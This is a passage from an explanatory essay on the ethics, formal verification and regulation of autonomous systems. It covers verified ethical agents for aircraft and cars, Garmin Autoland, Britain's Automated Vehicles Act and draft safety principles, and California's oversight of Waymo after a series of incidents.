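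People asked to approve the rules in advance may miss a mistake. Dennis and Fisher describe a smart home they helped to program with the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology that forbids, among other things, using a bad consequence as the means to a good one. The software gave people's safety a value of 10 and having the lights on a value of −1, because lights use electricity. When a fire broke out at night, people needed light to get out. Their safety clearly outweighed the harm of using electricity, but the software classed the lights as a bad means to a good end, so it would not evacuate the house.

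Each part of that model looked reasonable, and its designers had missed the problem. Dennis and Fisher therefore recommend two kinds of check. The first establishes that the program follows its rules, as the proof about the intruder does. The second tests whether the rules give the right answer in particular scenarios, such as always evacuating in a fire. The second would have caught the fault in the smart home, but it depends on someone thinking of the scenario and knowing the right answer.

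### From the air to the road

Members of the group have since applied similar methods to cars. *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* describes RoTRA, a program that identifies which parts of the UK Highway Code apply to a car's situation. The car sends RoTRA its beliefs, its intentions and whether it is in an emergency. RoTRA returns a list of actions, labelled "must" for legal duties and "should" for advice, and the car then decides what to do.

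Dennis, Fisher and their colleague Joe Collenette analysed all 307 rules in the code. They left out some, such as the advice not to wear tinted glasses in poor visibility, and split others into parts, leaving 313 rules in the program. If a car has left its fog lights on in clear weather, the program returns the instruction that it must switch them off. One test query took about a thousandth of a second on a desktop computer.

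They tried RoTRA in a simple simulation with two versions of a car. One followed all the rules, and the other, which they called "morally bankrupt", followed only the "must" rules. Both obeyed traffic lights and overtook safely, but the second car stayed in the overtaking lane afterwards and turned right across the path of oncoming traffic. The researchers would have failed it in a driving test. Under RoTRA, cars also "must" show consideration for others, but this car had no way to turn such a general duty into an action. The more specific "should" rules would have made it wait before turning.

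The researchers did not formally verify RoTRA or the cars. They suggest proving that a car never ignores a "must", but the proof would be useful only if the car's description of its situation were honest and correct. They mention Volkswagen, whose cars behaved differently in emissions tests than on the road. RoTRA also does not check whether its instructions conflict.

The group has formally checked only three of the Highway Code's rules, about 1% of the total, all on road junctions and in simulated traffic. They first modelled the design in UPPAAL, a model checker for systems with clocks, and verified 18 properties. The clocks helped them set time thresholds for the car's actions. They then used AJPF to verify 12 properties of the agent's program and to trace when and how the agent selected each rule.

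Alves, Dennis and Fisher, in *An Agent-based architecture with support to Ethical Decisions*, propose adding an ethical agent alongside the one that follows these junction rules. The ethical agent scores the possible outcomes and sends the car a recommendation. Keeping road users safe and keeping passengers safe are worth 10 points each, and obeying traffic rules is worth 9. Minor damage to the car subtracts 1 point, and damage to something like a road sign subtracts 2.

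In one example, the car has a green light but a pedestrian is hurrying across. Braking scores 10 for her safety and driving on scores 9 for obeying the rules, so the ethical agent recommends braking. Braking is also consistent with British law, under which a green light permits a driver to go only if the way is clear. In the other example, a second car is close behind, so braking endangers the passengers. Both options now score 10, and the ethical agent hands control to a human driver.

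*First steps towards an Ethical Agent for checking decision and behaviour*, an earlier paper by the same researchers, sketches a design that uses four ordered laws instead of scores and hands control to a person when every option breaks a law. The researchers had not yet implemented it when they published the paper. They cite the German ethics commission's view that programmers cannot settle genuine dilemmas in advance. But a car at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres a second, and a person who has not been watching the road may need several seconds to understand what is happening. The car has to do something in the meantime, so its programmers still have to settle the dilemma in advance.

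### An aircraft that landed itself

Garmin's emergency Autoland is already in use, but its designers gave it a much easier task than choosing the lesser harm. When the pilot cannot fly, it takes over the aircraft, chooses an airport, talks to air traffic control and lands. It was first certified in 2020, and Walsh (2026) reports in *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft* that more than 15 models now have it.

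Autoland's first reported use in a real emergency was on 20 December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air B200 with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure over Colorado. According to the Bulgarian broadcaster BNT's report *За първи път автопилот самостоятелно приземи самолет*, the system switched itself on and chose where to land based on distance and runway length. It radioed controllers that it would land on runway 30R at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver, in 19 minutes, and the aircraft landed safely.

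Early reports said the pilot was incapacitated, but AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Safely Lands King Air After Pilot Incapacitation* was later updated to say the crew had made a conscious decision. The head of Buffalo River Aviation, which operated the aircraft, said the pilots put on oxygen masks and chose to leave Autoland on. The company's statement, quoted in SlashGear's *First Emergency 'Autoland'*, said they were "prepared to resume manual control" if the system malfunctioned. SlashGear also reports that controllers could not reach the pilots and that the FAA was investigating, so the public account of the crew's decision comes mainly from their employer.

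Garmin had therefore settled the main priorities before the flight. Its engineers decided that Autoland could take control without asking after a loss of pressure, that pilots could take it back, and that distance and runway length would help determine where to land. They must also have decided how much further the aircraft should fly to reach a longer runway. But Autoland looks for an airport, so it does not have to compare a field full of people with a public road. The Colorado landing is good evidence that the system can complete an emergency landing, but it does not show how an aircraft should choose when no runway is within reach.

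Autoland also reverses the division of work between people and software in Alves and colleagues' ethical agent, which hands the hardest decisions to a person at the last moment. Autoland acted first, and the pilots had up to 19 minutes to watch it and step in. That is a much more realistic use of a human on call, but it works only if the emergency leaves enough time.

### Whether hand-written agents can cope with the unexpected

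One objection to agents like these is that people must write the agents' beliefs, plans and principles in advance, while real surroundings keep producing situations that nobody listed. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020), a survey that discusses the 2016 study, says that model checkers cannot currently handle dynamic change in real time.

Dennis and colleagues accept part of this. Their prototype assumes that the designers know every context in advance and that the aircraft is in only one at a time. If two contexts overlap, each may have its own ranking of principles, with no way to compare a principle in one with a principle in the other. For unknown contexts, they suggest that software representing the new surroundings could identify what would count as harming people or property there. They leave both problems to future work.

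The objection about real time is weaker, because the model checker finishes running before take-off. In flight, the agent only has to compare short lists of breaches. Even an unfamiliar emergency may produce a combination of breaches that the checker has already covered, as long as the breaches involve only the listed principles.

Supporters also reply that only the part of the system that makes the final decision has to be explicit. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) recommends giving a system's "executive decisions" to symbolic programs that engineers can inspect and verify. Dennis and Fisher propose an "ethical arbiter", a small rule-based program that receives evidence from several components. One component might assess safety and another privacy, each by whatever method suits it. Engineers could then prove properties of the arbiter and assess the other components separately.

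This is a good reason to think that the whole aircraft would not need hand-written rules. But the components that supply the evidence must still do the hardest work, such as recognizing people in a field. Dennis and Fisher acknowledge that the systems built so far either used very simple methods to get this evidence or received it ready-made.

The arbiter can also only choose from the plans it receives. If the planner overlooks an empty field, the arbiter may correctly choose the road, and the proof will still hold even though a harmless option existed. Researchers in Bristol were working on a robot whose ethical component could request more options if the first were not good enough. That would help if the planner had stopped searching too soon, but not if it was unable to recognize the field.

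Dennis and Fisher suggest that a system could learn its users' priorities instead of relying on a hand-written ranking. It could store them as explicit rules and check them again against standard scenarios, warning someone if the new priorities gave unacceptable results. The prototype's checks took less than half a minute per property, which was fast enough to run them between flights but too slow for an aircraft whose brakes have just failed on the runway.

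## What regulators test: Great Britain and California

Regulators of driverless cars have mostly asked for evidence other than formal proofs like those of Dennis and colleagues. Before anyone may use a self-driving vehicle in Great Britain, regulators will judge it largely by how it behaves. California also requires tests in advance, but in 2026 it gave officials new ways to act after a car breaks the law.

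### The British test

The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* lets the transport secretary authorise a vehicle only if it can drive "safely and legally" with nobody controlling it or watching the road in case they need to step in. The secretary judges this for particular places and conditions, so a car might pass for motorways and fail for city streets. "Safely" means to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" means with an "acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction". The Act therefore does not require proof that a car will never break the law, which no developer could supply for real roads.

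An infraction is anything the vehicle does that would be an offence, or would lead to a penalty charge, if a person were driving. The minister has to assume that nothing can be proved about this imaginary driver's state of mind. Speeding therefore counts, because a driver who speeds is guilty whatever she intended, but an offence that requires proof of intent apparently does not.

When judging safety, the minister must have particular regard to a published statement of safety principles. The principles must aim to make the vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make roads safer than they would be without the vehicles. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the statement before the minister can authorise any vehicle.

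The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024) distinguishes authorisation from type approval, the established process for checking vehicles and their parts against technical requirements. Authorisation determines whether legal responsibility shifts away from the person in the car. Each authorised vehicle must have a company that is responsible for how it drives.

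### Ten draft principles

In June 2026 the government published a draft statement for consultation, the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026). Under its ten principles, a self-driving vehicle should:

1. follow traffic law and the Highway Code;
2. stay under control at all times;
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards;
4. adapt to the road and the weather;
5. behave predictably;
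6. improve road safety for all, without a disproportionate increase in risk to any group;
7. interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk;
8. interact safely with the emergency services;
9. drive itself only within the limits of its design;
10. suit the territory where it will operate.

The tenth principle deals with learned norms. If a developer uses data from human drivers, or a comparison with them, to show that a vehicle is safe, those drivers should represent British drivers who are unimpaired and undistracted and who obey traffic rules. That would exclude the many drivers who speed on 30 mph roads. The principle seems to apply to evidence about a finished vehicle, so a developer might still train a network on data from speeding drivers if the car then drove lawfully.

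Some people had suggested a numerical target instead, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The department rejected this because Britain has no large self-driving fleets to supply the data, and the coming pilots will be too small. Risk varies between types of road, and some police forces' collision records have been unreliable. Collision figures would also arrive too late, because the minister has to decide before the vehicles are in wide use.

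The shortage of data is the strongest of these reasons. About 1,600 people die on Britain's roads each year, in some 330 billion vehicle miles of driving. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, a fleet would have to drive more than 600 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was no deadlier than average. Waymo drove about a tenth of that distance in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025. A fleet would need even more miles to show that it matched careful and competent drivers, who are safer than average.

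An examiner can watch how a vehicle behaves before it goes on sale. The agency that runs Britain's driving tests has worked with the vehicle approval agency to adapt its examiners' framework to automated vehicles. The department reasons that if each vehicle behaves as careful and competent drivers do, the fleet will be as safe as they are. That is less certain for software than for people, because a learner who passes a driving test can use common sense in situations the test did not cover, and an examiner cannot assume that a program can do the same.

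The act allows a standard higher than that of careful and competent drivers, but the department chose one equal to it. In an earlier consultation, 56% of respondents supported the careful and competent standard and 39% opposed it. When the government asked again in 2025, some respondents called the standard unambitious for machines that don't get tired or drunk, and thought it might make the public less willing to accept them. Others feared that a higher standard would delay the safety benefits. One warned that people might drive aggressively around a car that was too cautious.

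The department also objects that nobody has defined a higher standard. But it concedes that the responses produced no clear definition of "careful and competent" either, and participants in its public workshops found the phrase somewhat ambiguous. A higher standard need not be vaguer. Some participants proposed the advanced driving exam as a benchmark, and the Dutch vehicle authority defines a careful and competent driver as someone good enough to enter the driving examiners' training programme.

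A better argument for the lower standard is consistency with other countries. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe has drafted a regulation on automated driving systems that requires safety "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver". It also requires manufacturers to have a safety case, a system for managing safety and an evaluation of their test methods. British officials would check vehicles against the regulation during type approval. A stricter British standard could add requirements that manufacturers do not face elsewhere. As of June 2026 the regulation had not been adopted, and the department expected it to come into force in early 2027 if adopted.

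The consultation closed on 9 September. The technology trade body techUK supports the standard and its use of behaviours rather than numbers, but wants more guidance on how officials will apply them. According to techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, the department will analyse the responses before Parliament votes on a final statement, and another consultation, on the rest of the regulatory framework, should follow around the turn of the year.

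### May a car break a rule for safety?

The first principle requires cars to obey traffic law, but breaking a rule is sometimes the safer choice. *Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (Reed, Leiman and colleagues, 2021) examines two such cases, speeding and mounting the pavement.

Suppose a car doing 60 mph, the legal limit, is overtaking a lorry doing 50 mph when an oncoming vehicle appears. The car must gain another 20 metres on the lorry before it can pull in. At 60 mph, it would spend about 4.5 more seconds in the oncoming lane. Breaking the limit by accelerating to 70 mph at 2 m/s² would cut this to about 2.8 seconds. However, braking and dropping back may be safer, and a careful driver would rarely have started to overtake with so little room.

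Driving on the pavement is a harder case. A car in a narrow street could let an ambulance past by putting two wheels on an empty pavement. The Highway Code forbids driving on the pavement except to reach property or in an emergency, and advises drivers making way for emergency vehicles to avoid mounting the kerb. A programmer would have to specify how certain the car must be that nobody is about to step out of a doorway.

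Reed and colleagues conclude that current traffic rules do not suit automated vehicles and that writing a separate set for them would be inappropriate. They instead propose "ethical goal functions", which express how much different outcomes matter. Government bodies would define these functions with help from citizens and other interested groups. Developers would design cars to score as well as possible on them, while keeping some freedom to give their cars a distinct style. Each region could have its own function and update it over time.

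This would resemble Geisslinger and colleagues' planner with weights set by a government. It could settle the overtaking case, because the car would compare the risk of 1.7 more seconds in the wrong lane with the risk of driving faster. It is less convincing for the pavement, where pedestrians can relax because they expect cars to stay off it. Each exception weakens that expectation a little. A function that scored only the risk of each manoeuvre would leave this out, so a government would need to add a penalty for it.

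The ten draft principles contain no such function and are not ranked against one another. The first has no stated exception for safety, while the third calls for "contextually appropriate action to avoid or minimise harm". The draft also has no equivalent of Germany's ban on weighting lives by personal characteristics when harm is unavoidable. The minister must have regard to the principles but need not apply them mechanically, and techUK wants officials to judge behaviour proportionately and in context.

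A car that sped to avoid a crash would probably still commit an infraction under the act. A human driver might plead necessity, but that defence depends partly on what she believed, and the act treats the imaginary driver's state of mind as unprovable. The minister could choose not to punish the company. That may be fair after the event, but developers need to know how the car should resolve such conflicts before they write the software. The government could help by stating which principle prevails in common conflicts, as a rulebook does.

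### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody at the wheel hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during drop-off time. Other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), the child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV and, by Waymo's account, had minor injuries.

Waymo said the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit the child. According to Waymo's model, an attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 mph. A collision at 14 mph has more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph, so if the model is right, the car's quick braking spared the child a much worse injury.

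NHTSA is investigating whether the car used "appropriate caution" so close to a school, including whether it kept to the speed limit. That depends partly on how fast the car should have been going before the child appeared. Waymo's comparison does not address this, because it puts the human driver in the same situation as the car. It evaluates how well the car responded once the child was visible, but a careful driver might have slowed down earlier.

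A small reduction in speed could have made a large difference. For a given braking rate and distance, the square of a car's speed falls by a fixed amount. Here it fell by

17<sup>2</sup> − 6<sup>2</sup> = 253, and √253 ≈ 15.9.

A car that began at 15.9 mph and braked equally hard over the same distance would have stopped just before it reached the child. From 10 mph, it would have needed 40% of that distance to stop. These figures are rough, because Waymo's speeds are approximate and a slower car would have arrived a moment later, when the child would have been in a different place, but they show that a fast reaction cannot fully replace a lower speed.

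A regulator could define "careful" with a formula by requiring the car to be able to stop in time if a child steps out. A car that reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s² can stop within 5 metres from about 16 mph and within 3 metres from about 12 mph. Someone would have to choose the distance and decide when the rule applies, because a car that passed every parked vehicle at 12 mph would hold up traffic.

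The regulator could instead measure how fast careful drivers pass a school at drop-off time and compare the vehicle with them. The British draft would permit this if the drivers were representative and obeyed the rules. Under the draft, vehicles should also anticipate hazards and be considerate around children, so a British examiner could fail a car for approaching the school too fast even if it hit nobody.

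### California's notices to manufacturers

California has driverless taxis on its roads, and its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides who may run them. Under rules adopted in April 2026, a company must test each light vehicle design for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and then another 50,000 without one before it can apply to operate commercially. It must also prepare a safety case. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement* (2026) describes these requirements and a new procedure for traffic violations.

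A police officer in California who sees a driverless car apparently break a traffic law can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to its manufacturer. The reporting requirements took effect on 1 July 2026, according to the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026). The officer records the alleged violation, the number plate, the time and place, and that the car was driving itself. The manufacturer has 72 hours to send the notice to the DMV, or 24 hours if the officer thought the car posed a clear danger of injury. The DMV can then ask for video and for data on the car's speed, braking and steering.

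The notice has little legal force of its own. It creates no presumption that the vehicle is unsafe, and the manufacturer may dispute it, according to Public.Law's *Vehicle Code section 38752*. The California State Assembly's briefing for legislators, *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), notes that the law sets no penalty and leaves unclear what the DMV will do with a notice. But a human driver pays a fine and can eventually lose her licence.

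The police also don't have to send the DMV a copy, so the department depends on the accused company to report the accusation. The legislature could easily fix this by requiring the police to send one.

Notices matter more because the other reports that California requires don't count broken traffic laws. Companies must now report crashes, miles driven, certain system failures, cars stuck in traffic lanes and, during testing, hard braking. If a car ran a red light at an empty junction, the DMV would probably hear of it only if an officer were watching.

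An infraction will have greater consequences under British law. Once satisfied that a vehicle has committed one, the minister can order the responsible company to change its conduct, fine it, or make it compensate road users for loss, inconvenience or annoyance. The minister can also suspend the vehicle's authorisation, but cannot use the first three powers if an operator's breach of its licence duties wholly caused the infraction. This exception might cover a wrong answer from a remote assistant, like the one on East Oltorf Street, and officials would then have to pursue the operator instead.

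### Closed freeway lanes

The DMV's most useful new power is probably to restrict part of a company's service. Previously it could only suspend or revoke a permit, but it can now limit the number of cars and the areas, types of road, weather and hours in which they operate. Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop operating during school hours, without success. In California, the DMV could now impose such a limit. It has used this power to keep Waymo off freeways.

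In Phoenix, Arizona, one Waymo car drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and into planned roadworks on 11 April 2026, and five more did so on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo decided in June to recall 3,871 driving systems. Its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), gives these dates.

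At least one of the cars that entered a construction zone in May was carrying passengers. One told CBS News that the car sped up despite construction signs and lights while police chased it, and that he thought he and his fiancée were going to die (CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

Waymo attributed the fault to two causes, which could occur together. The cars sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone, and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. Waymo did not specify the hazards, but a car might have moved between two cones to get round something in its lane. The second cause resembles the school-bus fault, in which a reasonable instruction also outranked a more important one.

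The remedy gave construction zones a higher priority and improved the cars' ability to recognise them. It also made a car slow down when it detected that it might be in one, a sensible change because it can help even when the car is unsure. Waymo began installing the update on 16 June and resumed freeway service on 25 June, four days before every car had the update.

The fix may have seemed to work for more than four months. Then, on 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a closed construction area on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol cars on Interstate 280 in San Francisco during a traffic break, in which officers slow the traffic behind them. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes video of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

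On 11 November the DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". It noted that the new incidents had happened despite an earlier restriction and Waymo's corrective work. Waymo replied that the Route 101 incidents had caused no injuries or collisions. It suspended driverless freeway service in its other markets, but continued testing with specialists behind the wheel. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars may still use ordinary streets.

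The ban was a quick and fairly narrow response. Philip Koopman called it "more of a firm hand than we've seen before", according to WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026). He also said it will hurt Waymo's airport business. The accounts of the ban mention no notice of noncompliance, so the new procedure may not have been used. They also don't explain whether the cars on Route 101 failed for the same reasons as those in May.

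The ban was still in force in the latest reports, from the third week of November. According to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, it will last until Waymo shows that it has taken "effective corrective actions". The DMV has not set a numerical standard, and the evidence could be hard to collect. Waymo would need to encounter about 3,000 closures without a failure to show with 95% confidence that its cars wrongly enter fewer than one in 1,000. It could reach that number quickly in simulation, but the DMV would have to believe that the simulated cones, signs and lights were realistic.

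### What each method can find

Testing before use can prevent harm, and examiners can stage situations that are rare on the road, but they may not repeat them often enough to find a rare failure. If a car wrongly enters one in every 1,000 road closures, an examiner who stages 50 closures has about a 5% chance of seeing the failure. Action after the event can address any failure in real traffic, if somebody notices and reports it. The table compares a test before use with a police notice for five of Waymo's failures or possible failures.

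| Event | Test before use | Notice from an officer |
|---|---|---|
| Entering closed freeway lanes | Finds it if the fault is common and examiners stage closures | Finds it if police are at the roadworks |
| Passing police in a traffic break | Finds it only if examiners thought of it | Finds it, because officers are there |
| Passing school buses after a software update | Misses it unless examiners test the update | Finds it if an officer sees the car |
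| Possibly driving too fast near a school | Can examine the car's choice of speed | Probably misses it if the car keeps to the limit |
| Many cars stopping in a power cut | Misses it if examiners test one car at a time | May find single cars, but not the common cause |

The last row refers to a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025. With the traffic signals out, Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and one emergency dispatcher who called the company waited on hold for 53 minutes. A regulator can see this kind of problem only by looking at the whole fleet, because hundreds of cars stopping cautiously at dark junctions can block a city even if each one might pass a driving test.

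Software updates are the biggest difficulty with testing vehicles before use, because the car on the road may soon differ from the one that passed. The Department for Transport left updates out of the principles and expects to cover them in the conditions of each authorisation. Those conditions will need to specify when an updated vehicle must repeat a test. A strict rule might make a company wait for permission to repair a dangerous fault, while a loose one could let through another release like the one that caused the school-bus recall.

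Regulators who respond to incidents after they happen need to know whether an increase comes from worse driving or a larger fleet. The Los Angeles Times found that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company added vehicles, while its crash rate per mile was falling. The number of notices could also rise with the size of the fleet, even if the cars drove no worse. The DMV will now receive mileage figures, but to judge how cars handle roadworks or school buses, it would also need to know how often they encounter them. NHTSA requested the number of encounters in its school-bus investigation.

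Britain plans to combine the two approaches. The minister must report each year on how authorised vehicles perform and arrange for incidents to be identified and investigated, and can require police and local authorities to report them. Separate inspectors will study the causes of accidents without assigning blame, much as air accident investigators do. The law also provides for councils to publish speed limits and road closures in a common digital form. A car could then receive notice of planned roadworks before it reached the cones, though this would not have helped with the traffic break.

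Much of the evidence in both places comes from the companies. In October 2023 a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The car stopped and then dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. California's DMV revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had paused its video of the crash before the dragging began. British law makes it a crime for a company to withhold or misrepresent information that matters to a vehicle's safety, but officials still have to discover the offence.
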